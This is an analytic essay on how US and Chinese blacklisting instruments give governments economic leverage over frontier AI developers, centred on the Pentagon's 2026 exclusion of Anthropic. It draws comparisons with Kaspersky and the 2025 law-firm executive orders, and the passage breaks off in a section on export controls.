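# How much economic leverage government blacklisting gives states over frontier AI developers

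## What government blacklists cut off, and how their leverage is measured

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense excluded Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, from military work after the company refused to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use them. In June an order from the US Commerce Department took Anthropic's strongest models offline for 18 days. Until then, the question of how hard a state can press a company by such means had mostly concerned defence contractors and Chinese telecoms firms. It now concerns frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable current models or ones close to them.

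A blacklist is an official listing or order that stops others from buying from, selling to or investing in a named firm. Governments use blacklists to protect themselves from a supplier they distrust, to keep technology from a rival state, or to punish. They also use them as threats, and a listing with one official purpose can easily serve another. Most blacklists work by making it illegal for third parties, such as customers, suppliers or investors, to deal with the named firm, which can usually keep operating legally itself. The damage therefore depends on how many third parties the order binds, whether it covers all their business or only their government work, and how cautiously they interpret it.

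### The instruments and their legal reach

American law offers a range of such instruments, and China has built some of its own.

| Instrument | What it cuts off | Who has to obey | Does it reach business unrelated to government work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension and debarment | New federal contracts and many subcontracts; debarment ordinarily lasts up to three years, suspension while an investigation or court case runs | All executive agencies, and contractors choosing subcontractors | No |
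| Supply-chain-risk exclusion, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | A firm's products in military national security systems | The Pentagon, and contractors working on those systems | No |
| Supply-chain-risk exclusion, 41 U.S.C. 4713 (the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018) | A firm's information technology, in one purchase or a class of purchases | The agency that invokes it, and its contractors on those contracts | No |
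| Product bans written into law | Named makers' products, such as Kaspersky software or Huawei equipment | All agencies and their contractors | Kaspersky: no. Huawei: yes, where a contractor relies on the equipment anywhere in its business |
| Entity List | Goods, software and technology under US export rules, unless the supplier has a licence | Suppliers anywhere that handle such items | Yes |
| Denial order | All dealings in items under US export rules, the firm's own exports included | The firm and everyone who trades with it in such items | Yes |
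| Export order | Supply of one named product to foreigners without a licence | The developer itself | Yes |
| Investment ban | Purchases of a named firm's traded shares and bonds | American investors | Yes |
| Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies | Pentagon contracts, directly since June 2026 and through other sellers from June 2027 | The Pentagon and its suppliers | No, though investors may take the listing as a warning |
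| China's unreliable entity list | Trade with China, investment there, entry for staff | Chinese firms and authorities | Yes |
| China's security reviews | Sales of the reviewed product to operators of critical infrastructure | Those operators | Yes |

Debarment is the US government's usual tool for blacklisting contractors. Agencies use it against firms that have, for example, committed fraud or failed badly on earlier work. The agency must tell the firm why and hear its response, and federal rules allow debarment only to protect the government, never to punish the firm.

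The two supply-chain-risk statutes grew out of a fear of foreign sabotage. In 2010, Congress passed the provision that became section 3252. It was worried that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, only the Secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force can use the power, and only for national security systems, meaning those used in intelligence work, the command of forces, and weapons. The risk must be that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. A Secretary can then exclude a firm from a competition or tell a contractor not to hire it as a subcontractor.

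Section 3252 gives the firm no right to a hearing before the Secretary acts. The Secretary must consult procurement officials, state in writing that the step is necessary and that no milder one is reasonably available, and notify Congress. Until December 2024, the Secretary also needed a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, based on an intelligence assessment. Congress removed that requirement from the statute, which made the power quicker to use and so easier to use as a threat, although the Pentagon's own regulations still call for the assessment.

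Section 4713 (U.S. Code, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*) is broader in almost every respect. The head of any executive agency can invoke it for nearly any information technology, including services in which the technology is incidental, and the risk may come from "any person". An agency can also declare that a supplier is not a "responsible source", which disqualifies it from the contract. In exchange, the firm gets more protection, including notice, 30 days to respond and a yearly review of the decision. But an agency head who finds an urgent national security interest can act first and hear from the firm afterwards. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) describes how the Pentagon took that route against Anthropic.

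Neither statute stops a contractor from using the excluded product in unrelated work. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears all challenges to section 4713 exclusions, noted in April 2026 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had not barred contractors from using Claude on work for anyone else. Justice Department lawyers had already conceded this limit on section 3252, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026).

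A harder case is an engineer at a defence contractor who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under an ordinary commercial licence to write software for a military system. Anthropic is not a subcontractor in that case, and the government agreed in court that section 3252 does not forbid the use, but section 4713 might. *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, a client note from the law firm A&O Shearman, cites a standard contract clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook. The clause, *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), forbids using a banned source's products "as part of the performance" of a contract, even if no part of the product reaches the government. A contractor that finds such use has three business days to report it and ten to submit a plan for dealing with it.

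This clause may not apply to Anthropic. It covers formal orders under the 2018 Act. An exclusion order keeps a source out of new purchases, while a removal order makes agencies and contractors take a product out of systems already in use (Venable 2023). Exclusion orders can extend to subcontractors "at any tier", according to the regulation reproduced by FindLaw, but they affect private firms only in their role as federal contractors, under the scope provision in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Wiley noted that by April 2026 the government had issued no order under the Act against Anthropic. The Pentagon had made its own determination under section 4713, which binds its own purchasing.

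On 27 February, before any formal step, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Northern District of California later held that nothing in section 3252 gives a Secretary that power, and the government did not defend so wide a reading. A large contractor that wants to keep its Pentagon business may still follow the widest reading to be safe. Cutting more ties than the law requires in this way is called over-compliance.

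There is some direct evidence of pressure on contractors to drop Claude everywhere. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a July note by another law firm, describes agencies and large contractors sending certification forms that differ in scope, deadline and wording, sometimes several to the same company in one week. Some forms go to companies whose contracts lack the relevant clause, and some ask whether the company plans to adopt Anthropic's products in future. Many invoke the False Statements Act, so a careless answer can amount to a crime. For a mid-sized subcontractor, dropping Claude everywhere may well cost less than proving that it uses Claude only where permitted. That is an inference from the forms, though, and Mayer Brown advised its clients to resist and certify only what the contract requires.

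How many firms a government can threaten with these statutes depends on how courts read the words "adversary" and "any person". The California court held in August 2026 that an American supplier in a contract dispute did not fit section 3252. In September a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld the exclusion under section 4713, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. On the majority's reading, a supply chain risk requires no hostile intent, and the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, but its concern about the ruling rests on the objection of the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson. She objected that this reading makes a supplier a risk just for being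 willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Every frontier AI developer with a usage policy would then be a possible target. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November.

Congress has already written a wider ban than either statute allows. Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act names Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese equipment makers, and it forbids agencies to contract with any company that relies on their equipment, even if that equipment has nothing to do with government work. Agencies generally granted waivers that gave contractors time to find and replace the equipment, according to LexBlog. The ban on the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky is narrower. SamSearch's *FAR 4.2* summarises it as requiring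 contractors to keep Kaspersky software out of what they deliver and out of the environments where they perform the contract. A law modelled on section 889 and aimed at an AI developer would do roughly what Hegseth's post tried to do.

An export order acts directly on the developer, through an official letter requiring one company to get a licence before supplying a named product to foreigners. US export rules count the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export, so the order can apply to a company's own staff. The June 2026 order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. In response, the company switched the two models off for every customer, including those in the United States (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*). The Commerce Department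 lifted the order on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Chinese developers instead face the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of parties that can receive controlled goods and technology only under licence. The list is powerful because the controls cover a wide range of goods, including many chips made outside the United States with American technology. Beijing's own measures could hurt an American company with large sales in China, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not themselves offer their models in mainland China. Beijing therefore has little to cut off directly and would have to act through the companies that supply or finance them.

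### What a frontier developer lives on

A frontier AI developer spends heavily on computing power, funded by sales and investors. A company like Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which pay by usage for access to the models or buy subscriptions for their staff. Many of these customers buy through a cloud company (Amazon, Microsoft or Google) that offers the models alongside its own services. Cloud companies also rent the developer the data centres where it trains and runs its models, on chips from a few designers, mainly Nvidia. Because spending on the next model outpaces income from the last one, the developer must repeatedly raise very large sums from investors.

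A blacklist can cut a frontier AI developer off from government sales, contractor sales, supplies, foreign sales and capital. Debarment ends government sales, which is probably the least painful loss for a developer with mostly private customers. The agreement that Anthropic won from the Pentagon in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Contractor sales are everything the developer sells to companies that also work for the government. Many large American companies hold federal contracts, so it matters greatly where the law draws the line between covered and unrelated work. Supplies are chips and rented computing power, which the Entity List cuts off for Chinese developers. Export orders cut off foreign sales, and investment bans cut off capital.

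The channels overlap because the biggest cloud companies are part of several at once. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their customers, rent computing power to Anthropic and have invested in it, and all three hold Pentagon contracts. An order that forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic would have hurt Anthropic's contractor sales, supplies, capital and much of its foreign sales all at once. *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (Sherry, March 2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers studied the formal designation and concluded that Claude could stay available to every customer except the Pentagon, and that Google took the same position. Their reading of the statute's reach kept the loss of one customer from threatening Anthropic's survival.

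### When a threat works

Leverage is the expected loss a government can credibly threaten, compared with what its demand would cost the firm. For a firm that cares only about money, a threat works when

p × (m × T + F) > C

Here p is the chance that the government carries out the threat if the firm refuses, m is the profit the firm would lose each month, T is the number of months the blacklist would last, F is the loss that remains after the blacklist ends, and C is the cost of giving in.

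As an invented example, let p be 0.5, m $100 million, T 24 months and F $600 million. A blacklist would cost the firm $2.4 billion in lost monthly profit plus the $600 million, or $3 billion in total, so the expected loss is $1.5 billion. If the firm instead expects a court to stop the blacklist after one month, the total falls to $700 million and the expected loss to $350 million. If meeting the government's demand would cost $1 billion, the firm gives in when it expects 24 months of blacklisting and refuses the same threat when it expects one.

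With these figures the tipping point is 14 months. The firm can refuse without being certain that the courts will act quickly. If it sees a one-half chance of quick relief and otherwise expects the full 24 months, its average T is 12.5 months and its expected loss is $925 million, so it narrowly refuses. A government that wants its threats to work has good reason to choose an instrument that courts are slow to act on, even if that instrument does less damage per month.

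A court order that ends the blacklist shortens T but may do little about F. Customers who moved to a rival during the blacklist may stay there, and a bank or investor alarmed by it may ask for better terms next time. In the example, F alone accounts for $300 million of expected loss that no court can remove. Treating F as fixed is a simplification, since the lasting loss surely grows with the length of the blacklist.

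The cost of giving in is the hardest term for outsiders to estimate. It includes any sales the firm would lose by complying, and the chance that a firm which yields once will face another demand later. For some firms it also includes things that do not appear in their accounts. Anthropic told the California court that dropping its two limits would undercut the purpose for which its founders had set it up. That is a litigant's claim, but staff and customers who chose the company partly for its stance on safety can leave, which would cost it money. The D.C. Circuit pointed to evidence that refusing had helped Anthropic commercially in some respects, through a burst of public sympathy. Any such gain is subtracted from the left side of the inequality.

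The probability p should measure how much refusing raises a firm's chance of being blacklisted. If officials dislike a firm so much that they may blacklist it even after it complies, complying gives it little protection, and the threat gives them less leverage, however severe the blacklist. The formula also treats a $3 billion loss as three times as bad as a $1 billion loss, which is wrong for a company that depends on its next round of fundraising. A loss big enough to scare off investors can end the company, so even a small chance of one may matter far more than the formula implies.

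A threat to blacklist a firm is credible only if carrying it out would gain the state more than it loses after the firm has refused, when the state can no longer get the concession it wanted. Blacklisting may still remove a supplier the state sincerely considers dangerous, persuade other suppliers to accept its terms, and win political credit at home. But the state would also have to pay to replace the product, disrupt its own work during the switch, harm contractors, and risk an embarrassing defeat in court.

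Suppose, again with invented numbers, that replacing an AI model across military systems would cost $300 million and the disruption another $200 million, while the effect on other suppliers is worth $400 million to the Pentagon. Blacklisting would then lose the state $100 million, and a firm that knows this can refuse its demands. If a phase-out period cuts the total cost to $350 million, blacklisting gains the state $50 million and the threat becomes credible. Waivers and grace periods can therefore strengthen the threat of a blacklist, even though they make the blacklist look gentler.

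President Trump's February post on Anthropic gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase out its products, which fits this logic. Hegseth's threat at a meeting three days earlier also suggests that the government needed them. He had threatened either to exclude Anthropic or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to serve national security needs. The government said it could no longer trust Anthropic with the integrity of its models, but the Northern District of California concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company. If the aim was to make an example, the Pentagon stood to gain from carrying out its threat even if doing so also did it some harm, and other developers should put p higher.

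### How to measure the loss

Every term in the inequality has to be estimated. A firm's sales after a blacklisting should be compared with the counterfactual, meaning what they would have been without it. The most common mistake is to compare them with the firm's sales before the blacklisting. In a fast-growing industry, sales can rise after a listing and still be lower than they would have been otherwise. Suppose a hypothetical firm's monthly sales rise from $100 million to $120 million in the half-year after a listing, while sales at similar firms rise from $100 million to $150 million. The listing has then reduced the firm's sales by roughly $30 million a month.

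Comparing a blacklisted firm with similar firms tends to overstate its loss, because those firms often pick up its lost customers. If $10 million of each rival's new sales came from the blacklisted firm's former clients, the counterfactual was nearer $140 million and the loss nearer $20 million. This bias is hard to avoid for frontier AI developers, because there are only a few in the world and they all compete for the same contracts.

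For companies with listed shares, economists have a neater method, the event study. They first estimate how a share usually moves with the market, say 1.2% for every 1% move in the index. If the market falls by 1% and the share by 9% on the day of the news, the usual relation predicts a fall of 1.2%, and economists attribute the remaining 7.8 points, the "abnormal" return, to the news. For a company worth $50 billion, also an invented figure, that is a loss of $3.9 billion. Because share prices reflect investors' expectations, this figure combines lost profit, the likely length of the blacklist, lasting damage and the chance that a court steps in.

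This method understates the loss when a blacklisting follows threats or weeks of public dispute, because markets react only to new information. If investors had already thought the blacklist 50% likely, the market's reaction to the announcement would reflect only half of the loss, and the true figure in the example would be nearer $7.8 billion. Other news on the same day can distort the result in either direction, so researchers prefer to average over many listings when they can.

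Anthropic had no listed shares when the Pentagon and the Commerce Department acted. For a private company, the evidence is rougher: the prices investors pay in successive funding rounds, contract cancellations disclosed in court papers, and run-rate revenue, which is current sales scaled to a full year. A company that takes in $1 billion in a month has a run-rate of $12 billion, even if its sales fall the next month. Run-rate also measures revenue, while m in the inequality is profit. If serving $100 million of sales takes $40 million of computing, losing those sales reduces profit by $60 million. A developer with more demand than computing power may lose almost nothing, because it can sell the freed capacity to another customer.

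Estimates by the parties to a dispute need the most care. A company seeking an injunction, a court order that stops a government action, has to show serious harm, so it has a strong reason to estimate its losses high. It also wants to reassure its customers. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence of potentially large losses, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the public that the "vast majority" of its customers would notice nothing. Both statements can be true, since a few customers may account for a lot of money. The D.C. Circuit had both before it and called the precise amount of the harm "not fully clear".

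## Losing government customers: debarment, product bans and the 2025 law firm orders

Much of what economists know about losing government customers comes from firms that defrauded them. *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) found that shares in accused firms fell on news of fraud against the Pentagon, but fell less for large, influential contractors than for the rest.

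One explanation for that gap is that the Pentagon cannot do without its biggest suppliers. It buys submarines and fighter jets from a handful of companies, and banning one of them would leave nobody to service equipment it already owns. Investors know this, so they expect a fine where a small supplier would face debarment. Another explanation is that size alone shrinks the percentage, since a $20 million fraud in one division is small relative to a company worth $50 billion. If the first explanation is right, being hard to replace protects a firm, and the maker of the best AI model for some military task has a little of that protection. Under the second, a firm is protected only by having plenty of other business. Both are probably true to some degree.

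A share-price fall after a fraud case is also a rough measure of the cost of exclusion. It overstates what a ban alone would do to an honest firm, because it includes the effect of fines, legal bills and what investors learn about the managers. But many fraud cases never end in a ban, so investors were pricing in only a chance of exclusion, which biases the estimate downward.

In *An Economic Analysis of Debarment*, a theoretical paper, Auriol and Søreide (2017) concluded that debarment makes little difference in markets with many competitors. Where competitors are few, it can deter corruption, as long as firms value future public contracts and run some risk of detection. In a hypothetical example, if ten software firms bid for a job that costs $10 million to do, the winner may get $10.2 million, so a ban costs it $200,000 in lost profit per contract. If only two firms can do the job, the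 price may be $13 million, and a ban costs the firm $3 million per contract.

Debarment hurts a firm most in markets with few suppliers, but it also harms the government most there. Once the government has banned one of two suppliers, the other can charge a monopoly price, and Auriol and Søreide warn that debarment, when it works, makes it easier for the remaining suppliers to collude. The market for frontier AI models has few sellers, so both effects apply to it.

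Government contracts can affect a firm's growth as well as its profit. In *Procuring Firm Growth*, Ferraz, Finan and Szerman (2015) matched Brazilian federal contracts from 2004 to 2010 with employment records for every formally registered firm. They compared winners with firms that had competed for contracts and lost, rather than with all other firms, because well-run firms win more contracts and would have grown faster anyway. Winning at least one contract in a quarter raised a firm's growth in that quarter by 2.2 percentage points, and the effect lasted well beyond the contract itself.

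A blacklisted firm is like a bidder that loses every time, so these results suggest that it loses some growth as well as the contracts. That lost growth would belong in F, the lasting loss. But in a later talk also titled *Procuring Firm Growth*, Ferraz described the firms as small and medium-sized and held back by too little demand. He found no sign that they came to depend on public contracts or that public sales displaced private ones. A developer with more customers than computing power has the opposite problem, so the Brazilian estimate probably has little bearing on it.

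### Kaspersky and the spread from public to private buyers

None of this research covers a product that shops and households also buy. Kaspersky's antivirus software is the best test of that case. On 13 September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to identify Kaspersky software on their systems and to start removing it 90 days later. In December a ban covering the whole federal government became law. Neither measure barred private buyers from using the software.

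Kaspersky's direct loss from the US federal ban was tiny. Federal agencies held active licences worth less than $54,000 to the company, about 0.03% of its US subsidiary's annual sales, according to Kaspersky Lab's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Application for Preliminary Injunction* (2018). CyberScoop's *The Kaspersky Lab-U.S. government fight removed a miniscule amount of business* cites federal spending data showing about $157,000 in contracts over two fiscal years, when the American security firms FireEye and Symantec earned $51 million and $117 million from federal contracts. Nextgov's *Kaspersky Seeks Immediate Halt to Federal Government Ban* (2018) reported that 15% of agencies found Kaspersky products, but often in small offices that central IT departments did not oversee.

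Private sales fell much further. The company told the court that its US retail bookings (orders taken, before they count as revenue) were 37% lower in the third quarter of 2017 than a year earlier, and 61% lower in the fourth. Bookings from business customers fell by 33% and then 45%. The renewal rate among existing business customers dropped by 23 percentage points in the second half of the year. Losses from returned products between September and December rose from about $10,000 to about $237,000. The Express Tribune reported that retailers such as Best Buy pulled the software, and the company said some shops encouraged existing users to switch to a competitor.

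Kaspersky chose these figures to show a court that it had suffered serious harm. Two days after the filing, Kaspersky (2018) announced "a successful year", with worldwide revenue up 8% and North American bookings down by only 8%. The two accounts are compatible, because the North American figure includes Canada and the first half of the year, before the worst of the dispute. But either document alone gives a badly distorted idea of the damage.

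Kaspersky blamed the order and related government action for the 37% fall in its third-quarter retail sales, but the timing only partly supports this. The order was in force for the last 18 of the quarter's 92 days. If sales normally arrive evenly, selling nothing at all in those 18 days would have cut quarterly sales by about 20%, so retail sales must already have been down by a fifth or more before the order. Members of Congress had been pressing the government about Kaspersky since early 2017, and rumours about Kremlin hackers had circulated for months before the ban. The order probably made an existing loss of customers much worse, but the two effects cannot be separated using the filing's figures.

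Kaspersky's annual results cover a longer period and are less partisan, although they also come from the company. The table combines the worldwide figures and regional growth rates in Kaspersky's release with those in Kaspersky (2019), Kaspersky (2020) and Kaspersky (2021). The 2016 revenue comes from Reuters' *Kaspersky Lab 2017 revenue up 8 percent, North America sales fall*. The last two columns compound the yearly growth rates from a 2016 base of 100, so 92 means 8% below the 2016 level.

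| Year | Worldwide revenue | North American bookings, change on the year | North American bookings (2016 = 100) | European bookings (2016 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $644 million | | 100 | 100 |
| 2017 | $698 million | −8% | 92 | 98 |
| 2018 | $705 million | −25% | 69 | 104 |
| 2019 | $685 million | −7% | 64 | 103 |
| 2020 | $704 million | flat | 64 | 109 |

By 2020 the company's North American business was about 36% smaller than in 2016, while its worldwide revenue had grown by 9%. The biggest annual fall came in 2018, the first full year after the order. The decline stopped after 2019, presumably because the remaining customers had heard the accusations and were not concerned by them.

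Europe is a rough counterfactual because it is also a mature market where the company sold the same products. If North American bookings had followed the European path, they would have reached 109 in 2020 instead of 64, a shortfall of about 41%. The true shortfall may be larger, because European buyers had heard the same accusations and some European governments had worries of their own. But some American customers would have left because of the press reports even if the government had done nothing.

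The United States supplied about a quarter of the company's worldwide bookings in 2016, or roughly $160 million a year. A loss of 36% to 41% would be roughly $58 million to $72 million a year by 2020, about a thousand times the value of the federal licences. Even if the order caused only a tenth of the decline, the company would have lost about a hundred times as much private business as federal business.

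Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly dismissed Kaspersky's challenge in May 2018. The Justice Department had argued in the U.S. government's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs* (2018) that the company would suffer no irreparable harm without an injunction. Kollar-Kotelly ruled that the ban was not a punishment, and that it had the side effect of "foreclosing one small source of revenue for a large multinational corporation". That accurately describes federal sales but leaves out nearly all the money involved. Kaspersky also lost on appeal (ITPro, *Kaspersky loses Court of Appeals battle to reverse US government ban*).

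In June 2024 the Commerce Department went much further and barred Kaspersky from providing antivirus software to anyone in the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). New sales had to stop on 20 July. Kaspersky announced that it would close its US business, Axios' *Kaspersky Lab shutting down U.S. operations* (2024) reported. The closure eliminated fewer than 50 American jobs, whereas the company had employed 281 people in the country before the 2017 order.

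By the time the United States banned Kaspersky's products outright, the company's annual American sales had shrunk from about $160 million to about $72 million. The later figure combines two sources. CircleID's *Kaspersky Lab to Shut Down US Operations Amid Federal Ban* (2024) puts the United States at nearly 10% of worldwide revenue, and Bitdefender's *Kaspersky Closes US Offices, Lays Off Staff Following Sales Ban*, a blog post by a rival antivirus maker, gives that revenue as $721 million for 2023. The years of suspicion that accompanied the earlier government-only ban therefore cost the company more annual sales than the outright ban did. However, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 surely accounts for part of the earlier loss, since it gave Western customers a new reason to drop a Moscow company.

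Kaspersky's total sales held up. Kaspersky (2025) reported record sales of $822 million for 2024, the year it lost the American market, and Kaspersky (2026) reported 4% growth at fixed exchange rates for 2025. The company seems to have changed how it measures sales, so the 2024 figure is not comparable with earlier ones. It described that figure as 7% growth at actual exchange rates, which implies sales of about $768 million in 2023, but it had reported $721 million for that year. Kaspersky made more than 85% of its sales outside Russia in 2016, and it found enough buyers in Russia, the Middle East and Latin America to make up for those it lost. An American AI developer that lost its private customers at home would find them harder to replace.

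### The orders against American law firms

Kaspersky had its headquarters in a rival state, and private buyers had their own reasons to distrust it. In spring 2025 President Trump used government business to put pressure on domestic law firms that nobody suspected of sabotage. His executive order of 6 March against Perkins Coie suspended its lawyers' security clearances and restricted their access to federal buildings and officials. It also told agencies to require government contractors to disclose any business with the firm, and to end, where the law allowed, contracts for which contractors had hired it. The stated grounds were the firm's work for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and diversity policies that the administration called discriminatory.

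Law firms sell relatively little to the government, but the orders threatened their clients, many of which sell a great deal to it. Perkins Coie told the court that its 15 biggest clients all held, competed for or worked under government contracts, and supplied about a quarter of its revenue. Jenner & Block, another target, said more than 40% of its revenue came from clients with ties to government contracting. These are again litigants' figures, but the client lists of large American firms make them plausible.

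| Firm | Date of order (2025) | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | 6 March | Sued | Judge struck the order down, 2 May |
| Paul Weiss | 14 March | Settled | President withdrew the order after a deal on 20 March |
| Jenner & Block | 25 March | Sued | Judge struck the order down, 23 May |
| WilmerHale | 27 March | Sued | Judge struck the order down, 27 May |
| Susman Godfrey | 9 April | Sued | Judge struck the order down, 27 June |

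Paul Weiss promised $40 million of free legal work for causes that it and the administration both supported, and agreed to change its diversity practices. Eight more firms then made deals before any order named them: Skadden, Willkie, Milbank, Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman and Cadwalader. Each promised $100 million or $125 million of free work, bringing the total, including Paul Weiss, to $940 million. Several of the deals also settled or headed off federal inquiries into the firms' hiring.

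All nine deals came after 12 March, when Judge Beryl Howell temporarily blocked the main provisions of the order against Perkins Coie, six days after it was issued. The firms therefore had good reason to expect a small T in the inequality, and on that basis most of them should have refused to settle. They settled anyway, which suggests that they were worried about a loss that no injunction could remove. Brad Karp, then the chairman of Paul Weiss, wrote to his staff that even a victory in court would not have solved the problem, because clients saw the firm as "persona non grata" with the administration. He added that rival firms had already begun to pursue its clients and recruit its lawyers.

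Giving in also looked inexpensive. Paul Weiss had revenue of about $2.6 billion in 2024, so $40 million of free work, spread over several years, was a fraction of 1% of its revenue each year. Large firms already do a good deal of free work, and an hour of a lawyer's time costs a firm less than it charges for it. A firm that saw even a one-in-ten chance of losing a fifth of its clients could expect to lose more by refusing.

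That calculation left out some consequences of settling. Several prominent litigators, including Karen Dunn, left Paul Weiss to found their own firm. Microsoft moved a shareholder case from Simpson Thacher, which had settled, to Jenner & Block, which was suing. Clients in disputes with the government want lawyers who will not back down from it, so for firms that depend on such cases, giving in would damage the reputation they sell. Corporate deal-making depends more on goodwill in Washington, because federal agencies review mergers. The four firms that sued do a lot of litigation, while several of those that settled earn much of their money from deals. Differences in C may therefore explain better than differences in courage which firms fought.

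Who came out ahead is still disputed. Masnick (2026), in *paul weiss*, a fiercely critical account of the deals, cites the legal commentator David Lat as saying in mid-2026 that the firms that settled had not done so badly. Masnick disagrees, and points out that those firms were by then in a new fight with Trump over the deals. It is unclear how much of the promised work they ever did. But large firms have mostly stayed out of lawsuits against the administration's policies, which the administration may have valued more than free legal work. Perkins Coie had said that clients left within days of the order, but in November 2025 it agreed to merge with the London-based firm Ashurst, which evidently still thought its business worth having.

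Judges appointed by presidents of both parties ruled for the four firms that sued, mainly because the orders punished them for their clients and the positions they had argued. The administration argues that the president has wide discretion over security clearances and over whom the government does business with, and it appealed all four rulings to the D.C. Circuit. In early March 2026 the Justice Department moved to drop the appeals, then reversed itself a day later. In July, Masnick wrote that the firms that fought still "keep winning in court". The American Bar Association, the main professional body for lawyers, has also sued over the orders, with Susman Godfrey as its counsel. Law360's *DOJ Renews Bid To Oust Susman From ABA Trump EO Case* reports that the Justice Department has asked the judge more than once to disqualify Susman from that case, arguing that its lawyers might have to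 testify.

The government lost in the trial court every time a law firm sued, but it still obtained nine deals, eight of them without issuing an order. The threat of a blacklist that would fail in court can evidently secure compliance if the targets fear losing their own customers more than they fear the government.

### What makes the loss large

A simple sum brings the contractors, Kaspersky and the law firms onto one scale. Let g be the share of a firm's revenue that comes from the government, and s the share of its private revenue that leaves because of the ban. Before the firm finds any replacement customers, it loses

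g + (1 − g) × s

of its revenue. A shipbuilder with g of 0.9 loses nearly everything whatever its private customers do. For Kaspersky's American business g was 0.0003, and s was somewhere around 0.36 after three years, so almost the whole loss came from the second term. A firm that makes 2% of its sales to the government loses more from its private customers than from the ban itself as soon as slightly more than 2% of them leave. Most frontier AI developers are closer to Kaspersky than to the shipbuilder in this respect, and for them the forecast of s matters far more than the size of any federal contract.

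Private customers leave a blacklisted firm for two reasons. Some take the ban as evidence of a problem with the product. An Amazon reviewer quoted in Kaspersky's filing had removed the software from every computer he owned after reading that federal agencies had banned it. That was a reasonable inference, because antivirus software has the same deep access to home computers as to government ones. Chris Krebs, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, said at the time that the order was "a fairly strong signal". Other customers think the product is fine but leave because they fear the government, which is over-compliance in the strict sense. Kaspersky told the court that business customers who cancelled purchases often still thought its software the best available, but felt unable to buy it after the order. The 6 March order against Perkins Coie gave clients no reason to doubt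 its lawyers' competence, so practically all of the firm's losses were of this second kind.

How long the loss lasts depends partly on whether customers left because they feared the government or because they distrusted the product. A firm can hope to win back customers who fear the government once a court or a new administration removes the threat, but customers who distrust the product need new evidence about it. Kaspersky offered its source code for inspection, moved data processing to Switzerland and opened centres where customers could check its work, yet its North American sales only levelled off. An AI developer that a government excludes over hidden flaws or foreign control would face the same distrust. Excluding a developer for limiting how the armed forces may use its models, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, gives private buyers little evidence about whether the product works.

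A blacklisted firm is in the weakest position when its product is easy for everyone to replace. Consumers can replace an antivirus program in an afternoon, and annual subscriptions give them a regular occasion to leave. A company can move a new lawsuit to another law firm almost as easily, though moving one that is halfway through is expensive. Businesses that have built an AI model into their own software must test and rewrite that software before they can switch, which slows the developer's losses, but many already use models from several developers and can shift new work at once. A ban is harder to carry out when the government itself would struggle to replace the product, as with the largest defence contractors. Kaspersky's software was easy for everyone to replace, and the company had so few federal customers that the government gave up almost nothing by banning it.

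## Losing suppliers: trade blacklists and export licences

Kaspersky lost most of its American customers but kept making the same product for everyone else. A supply ban can stop production entirely, for example by leaving a phone maker without chips even if customers want its phones as much as before.

### How a supply ban works

American supply bans are based on the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules for goods, software and technology leaving the country. The rules apply to an item regardless of who sells it. They cover everything made in the United States, and foreign products in which controlled American parts make up more than a set share of the value, usually 25%. At that threshold, a $10,000 server assembled in Malaysia is covered if it contains $3,000 of controlled American chips, but not if it contains $2,000.

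The foreign direct product rule goes further, covering goods with no American parts if certain American technology, software or machinery went into making them. Chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea depend on American machines, so the rule can cover nearly all the world's advanced chips. Its stricter versions apply only to firms whose Entity List entries carry a special footnote (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026, *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*).

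Most ordinary goods covered by the export rules can go to most countries without a licence. Once a firm is on the Entity List, though, its suppliers in practice need a licence to send it any covered item. The department starts from a "presumption of denial" for the vast majority of blacklisted Chinese firms and considers applications for the others case by case. A denial order allows almost no licences.

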